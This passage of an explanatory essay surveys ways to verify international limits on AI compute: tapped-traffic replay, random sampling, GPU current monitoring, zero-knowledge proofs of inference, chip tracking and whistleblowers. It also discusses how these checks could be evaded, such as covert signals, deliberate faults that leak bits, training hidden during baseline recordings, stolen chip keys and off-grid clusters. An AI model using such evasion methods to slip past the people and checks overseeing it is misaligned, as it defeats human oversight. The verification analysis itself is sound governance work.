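The repeated answer has to match the original exactly. Otherwise the Prover could hide messages in the small differences, and the three machines might keep producing different answers. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with how many requests they process together. Cankaya would have the Prover log how many requests it processed together, plus the exact weights, chip type and software. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition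 on a small model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet efficient.

| | Learns | Has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier** | Hashes of all the traffic and when they arrived; results of the sampled checks; any labels that the Prover volunteers | Its own tap electronics and replay machine; the fibre splitters; the guards and inspectors who make sure that no cable bypasses the tap |
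| **Prover** | Everything that the Verifier receives, and which data it picked | Its own replay machine; the equipment that cleans outgoing signals; the fibre splitters; the seal on the room |

The shared parts are the simplest ones. A fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and either side can inspect one under a microscope. The system should ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because the Verifier learns whether the Prover is complying and little else.

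The trade-off would remain. Guards and inspectors learn the layout of the site, and in the sealed room a machine built by the Verifier handles the Prover's weights, code and customers' data in readable form. Cankaya thinks hidden signals from the Prover's servers would be tolerable if they were slow enough, because the results of a large job would take too long to get out. In the sealed room, however, leaking even a few bits could matter. For instance, the Verifier's machine could leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults are acceptable. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

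### What a random sample proves

If a fraction p of the declared jobs are false, and checking a false job always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

P = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the Verifier has a 95% chance of catching a Prover who misreports one job in 1,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so the Verifier can check a smaller share of jobs as data centres grow.

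Misreporting even a small fraction of computing could matter, because 0.1% of the world's AI chips could complete several runs the size of GPT-5 in a year. Repeated sampling helps catch misreporting on this scale. If the Prover misreports one job in 10,000, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of catching at least one false report. With 3,000 checks every month, the chance over a year is 97%. Cankaya argues that such odds should deter a state that needs to keep its cheating secret, since a single detection would expose it.

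Deterrence also depends on what happens after a failed check. A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses mismatches too readily, a cheater can blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal rate of errors beforehand and agree on steps for investigating mismatches, but does not specify the steps.

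The sample is also only as reliable as the record it comes from. A tap on the outside link is meant to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving, though the Prover can still run the job. The tap works only if the results have no other way out, including by radio or through the power lines. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

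### Detecting training from the power supply

Putting a sensor around a power cable is much simpler than recording and repeating jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether the current flowing to a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, reveals forbidden training. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of current while the hardware idled, ran inference or trained a model. The method needs no examples of cheating because Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and had it flag anything that looked different.

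It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, more than any inspectorate could follow up. Since the rate is based on a single alarm, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 63,000 an hour.

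The Verifier might be able to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only clusters, because a large training run would set off many chips together. At Kimpson's rate, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm in any ten seconds. The year-long run in Shavit's example uses 314 chips, most of which would probably raise the alarm within seconds of starting. This would work only if false alarms are independent, but a routine software update might set off thousands of chips at once.

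The method's main weakness is its reliance on a recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and then miss hidden training, with no false alarms about declared work to reveal the problem. The Verifier therefore has to know what the chip was doing during the recording. It could find out by repeating the jobs from tapped traffic, so the sensor may work better alongside taps than as a cheap replacement for them.

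### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. With such proofs, the Verifier's machines would never have to handle the Prover's secrets, so the sealed room would be unnecessary. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a much faster prototype, FlashProve. The AI company commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, and each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic mainly wants customers to be able to check whether a middleman has substituted a cheaper model, but it also suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

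Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, whereas the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The normal runs used eight H100s, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across all the runs and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

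Proving every answer would take far too much computing, but a Verifier who samples needs proofs for only some of them. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in under eight hours. For models of this size, the computing required is no longer a convincing objection to sampled proofs of inference.

A proof that certain weights produced a certain answer also does not show that the answer was put to a permitted use or that the other chips in the building were idle. The customer who checks a FlashProve proof already has the question and the answer, but a treaty Verifier should see neither, so a treaty version would have to refer to hashed traffic instead. That may be difficult because, as Cankaya notes, zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips round as they go, so a proved answer may not exactly match the one the tap recorded. Pogorelec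 adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the running code all agree.

### Inference only, or training as well

FlashProve and the summary request both concern inference, which is easier to verify than training. An inference job starts from fixed weights, needs little input and is quick to repeat. For inference, Cankaya would put the tap around groups of a few hundred chips, since the heaviest traffic stays inside each group. In training, chips across the whole cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, so the Verifier has to enclose the entire cluster or tap much faster internal cables. The Verifier also has to check a training transcript, and no method for doing this is yet good enough to use against a state.

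Some people would therefore verify only inference, an approach that is part of the AI 2040 plan for slowing AI development. Under such an agreement, states would stop training and data centres could run only approved models. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the verification tools are not ready. With working tools, the data centres could run again, which would make a pause much less costly.

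The argument for verifying training as well is that states may never agree to halt it completely. A halt would also stop training that makes models safer or serves medicine. If states limit training instead, they have to show that their remaining runs obey the rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are working on proofs of this. Cankaya wants broad coverage because totals such as a model's training compute, or the share of chips doing inference, reveal little about whether a state obeys rules on how its models reason or what they are for. Cankaya would collect enough evidence to identify every pass through a model, and asks readers whether this is too ambitious. Collecting this much evidence would let states change the rules later without changing the equipment, but far more of the Prover's secrets could end up in the sealed room.

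Inference-only verification will probably be ready first. But it needs a reliable line between inference and training, and much reinforcement learning resembles inference.

### Early trials

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has tested parts of such a system. It has compared types of network tap and is investigating whether simple fibre splitters work on the fastest data-centre cables, which will help determine how soon anyone can monitor training in this way. It has also tried memory wiping, in which the Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces back to confirm there is no room for anything else. In an early test, wiping a full rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Wiping only the working memory would take perhaps tens of minutes.

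These tests show that some components work, and roughly how well, but not that a complete system can get from tapping the data to reaching a verdict in a busy data centre, or withstand a government trying to defeat it. Lucid, another company with a pilot, does not appear to have published any results. Cankaya warns that a state could practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only the ones that work reliably. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) with control over the test plan and a commitment to publish its results, even if negative.

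## Finding undeclared computing and deciding how much doubt to accept

A network tap records only its own cable, and a random sample can include only jobs on the Prover's list. A Prover could therefore pass every check on its declared data centres while running a forbidden job in a building the Verifier doesn't know about, and no amount of sampling from the list would find that job. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes doing prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors as the basic way around almost any limit on AI research. Lifland has companies in mind, but states are a harder case because a state can also tell its customs officers and power companies to keep quiet.

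### Following the chips or looking for the building

A Verifier can search for secret data centres using satellite images, electricity data and spies, or it can track each AI chip from the factory onwards. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would do both, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Distributed training lets many sites act as one, so there may be no large building to find, and covert data centres may be hard to detect. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity the agreement regulates, and they come from a narrow supply chain that monitors can watch.

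Tracking chips also gives the Verifier a total to check against, which an unsuccessful search for secret buildings does not. If factories have made 20 million chips and inspectors can find 19.7 million, somebody has to account for the other 300,000, some of which will be broken or in warehouses.

But the total has to be right. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI chips by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. Treaty inspectors with access to manufacturers' records should be able to count more accurately than outside researchers, but they would need those records from every country that makes advanced chips, including China.

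For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart's low-tech option is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. The high-tech option is for each chip to prove its location, which would require better security than current chips have.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true figure could be very different, because researchers have to model the smuggling that hasn't been exposed. Indictments and journalists have exposed over ten schemes,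 which set a minimum. The total is twice that minimum if these schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times the minimum if they account for a tenth.

Most of these chips are made outside the United States and may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, so smugglers have several chances to divert them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and corporate records to trace likely smuggling routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asia.

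These smugglers were evading an American rule that China had no duty to enforce. A treaty would give China that duty, so the same losses need not continue. But chips already in China under false paperwork would be among the hardest to locate when a treaty began, unless the Chinese government chose to declare them.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assesses ways to check where exported chips are. Only two, on-site inspections and "pings", met its standards for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In a ping, a server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot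 make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can have another device reply from the permitted location.

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and on-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still think pings have serious shortcomings, and expect them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs without stopping smuggling altogether. Pings may work less well under a treaty, because a government has better laboratories than a smuggler for extracting keys. A government could also keep a hidden cluster off the internet, so the Verifier would know that some chips had stopped replying but not where they were.

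### People who know the secret

A hidden site needs people to install the chips, maintain them and run the training. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on such people, and these layers can work even if the Verifier does not know that the site exists.

Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations privately, with some protection from their own government. They are simple and need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. A government would pick the people least likely to talk, and it may need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

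Interviews could expose contradictions between engineers' accounts, but they fail if the engineers lie well enough. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit informants without the other side's consent. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. But a government that relies on secret sources may struggle to convince others of a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that these methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's computing but not reliably what the state computes. That may be enough for a hidden site, because under a treaty that requires states to declare their large clusters, an undeclared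 one is a violation whatever it is used for.

### Whether the layers fail together

If six independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. If the layers always fail together, the chance is only 50%. Most real cases would fall in between. If there is a 10% chance that a single cause disables all six layers, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of detection is 88.6%, and adding more layers could not raise it above 90%.

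Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". That seems reasonable for a known data centre, where bribing an engineer doesn't change the reading on a power meter, but less so for a hidden site, which has no taps or sensors from the Verifier. Three independent layers, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation, would together catch 87.5% of violations. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence are not fully independent, because a small, loyal and isolated team could defeat all three. Chip tracking is valuable here mainly because it fails for different reasons.

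### What three proposals demand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that moves AI closer to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

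AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side leaves its newest data centres exposed to the other.

Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could verify under unfavourable conditions, rather than proposing a single treaty. In these conditions, training works well across scattered sites, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover even that work.

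| | What states would restrict | What verification has to achieve | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Locate existing chips, track new ones, monitor their use, and detect banned research through interviews and whistleblowers | Technically sufficient now, according to its authors, but without political support |
| AI Futures Project | The pace of AI development until 2040 | Account for nearly all AI compute, reportedly 98.5% or about 99% | Reportedly one to two years to develop the technology |
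| Harack and colleagues | Various; the closest case is rules for computing in data centres | Check computations without exposing secrets, using dedicated hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort |

The disagreement about readiness is smaller than it looks because the two sides have different requirements. Scher and colleagues would accept intrusive access and some risk of leaks to stop dangerous development soon. Harack and colleagues require a system that protects even military secrets, which takes longer to build. Neither approach helps a government that wants strong verification immediately but refuses access.

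The two figures for Plan A come from secondary accounts. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, reports 98.5% chip tracking. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan seeks declarations and new equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute.

### How much the last 1.5% could do

Epoch AI's correction implies a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. If 1.5% of that were undeclared, it would come to 300,000. At 40% of an H100's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 180 days (15.6 million seconds), the hidden chips could perform

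300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.6 million ≈ 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for smaller shares and compares the results with GPT-5's 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

| Undeclared share of 20 million | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 180 days | Training runs the size of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 1.9×10²⁷ | 28 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 1.2×10²⁷ | 19 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1.2×10²⁶ | 2 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 6.2×10²⁵ | just under 1 |
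| 0.0008% | 160 | 10²⁴ | about one-seventieth |

The Verifier would have to account for about 99.95% of the stock to rule out a hidden training run the size of GPT-5 within six months. Compliance with the draft treaty's limit would be much harder to verify, because 160 undeclared chips could reach that limit in six months and 300,000 could reach it in less than two and a half hours.

These figures assume that all the missing chips work, belong to one violator and train together efficiently. Many might instead be scattered among unrelated owners. Gathering them in one place would also make them easier to detect, because an H100 can draw 700 watts, so 300,000 would need about 210 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Spreading them out would make them harder to detect but would slow training. Searching for buildings is therefore a useful backup to tracking chips when looking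 for large hidden clusters, but a site with 160 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

How much the unaccounted-for chips matter also depends on what the treaty allows everyone else to do. A cheater with 1.5% of chips is a small competitor if the other 98.5% are still running advanced AI under supervision, but could get ahead if the treaty has shut them down. A strict halt therefore requires accounting for a larger share of chips than a managed slowdown does, even though a halt is easier to check at a known site.

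There is also doubt about the declared chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that robust audits could keep AI companies' reports of their compute use accurate to within about 6%, even if the companies were under strong pressure to cheat. If treaty checks were no more accurate than that, the doubt about declared chips would be about four times as large as the doubt about missing ones.

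*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that the IAEA aims for timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Its inspectors do not try to account for every gram. An AI treaty would similarly need to define how many hidden chips are too many and how quickly the Verifier must find them. The chip threshold would keep falling as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

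### Three inspections or seven

Calculations like these cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

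Daley draws three warnings for AI from arms control. The first is the trade-off between transparency and security. The second is that better analysis reveals more from data that looks harmless. A series of reports on total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and study them later with better AI. The third is that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification, and opponents of a deal can exploit any remaining doubt. For example, opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction.

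Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder.

This is possible but not inevitable. The INF negotiators accepted inspections that might miss some violations, and Panda warns against planning for the worst case. Daley proposes slowing the cycle by having experts from both sides test what each method detects and what information it leaks, under threat models agreed in advance. Opponents would then find it harder to come up with a new way of cheating each time a deal came close. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for nuclear negotiators, but it spent two decades developing and testing methods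 that the 1996 test-ban treaty later used, and AI experts are unlikely to have that long.

### Whether both governments want a deal

Friedman objects that Plan A treats a system that states can monitor as if it were an agreement they would accept. Sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up would make the plan attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better sensors would not change either government's view. Friedman also disputes the claim that the system needs no trust, since each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip industry, would have demands of their own.

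AI 2040 concedes some of this. According to Friedman, its authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Plan A is a recommendation, so low odds do not refute it, but verification cannot create the political will that the plan assumes.

Daley considers a modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. The country in the lead may have the least reason to agree. If a big enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the country behind would welcome the warning, but the leader would lose by giving it. The deal makes more sense if neither country is confident that it could keep a lead.

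Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence built too soon would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, so no one would gain by building it first. If both governments believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat and could tolerate more doubt about each other's compliance. A government that expects to control superintelligence would see a large gain in building it first and want near-certainty that the other side was complying. The acceptable amount of doubt therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence can be controlled, a scientific question that experts have not settled.

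Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, propose turning broad goals into specific claims that inspectors can check, and developing the methods through research that both countries trust. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities. Their joint paper partly answers the pessimists by showing that researchers from rival countries can agree on how to approach the problem, though it does not commit either government.

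Governments have so far moved cautiously. The US–China incident channel and "Super Intelligence" dialogue resemble the modest first steps that Friedman favours, such as crisis hotlines and notifications. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* records that the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed its members. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.
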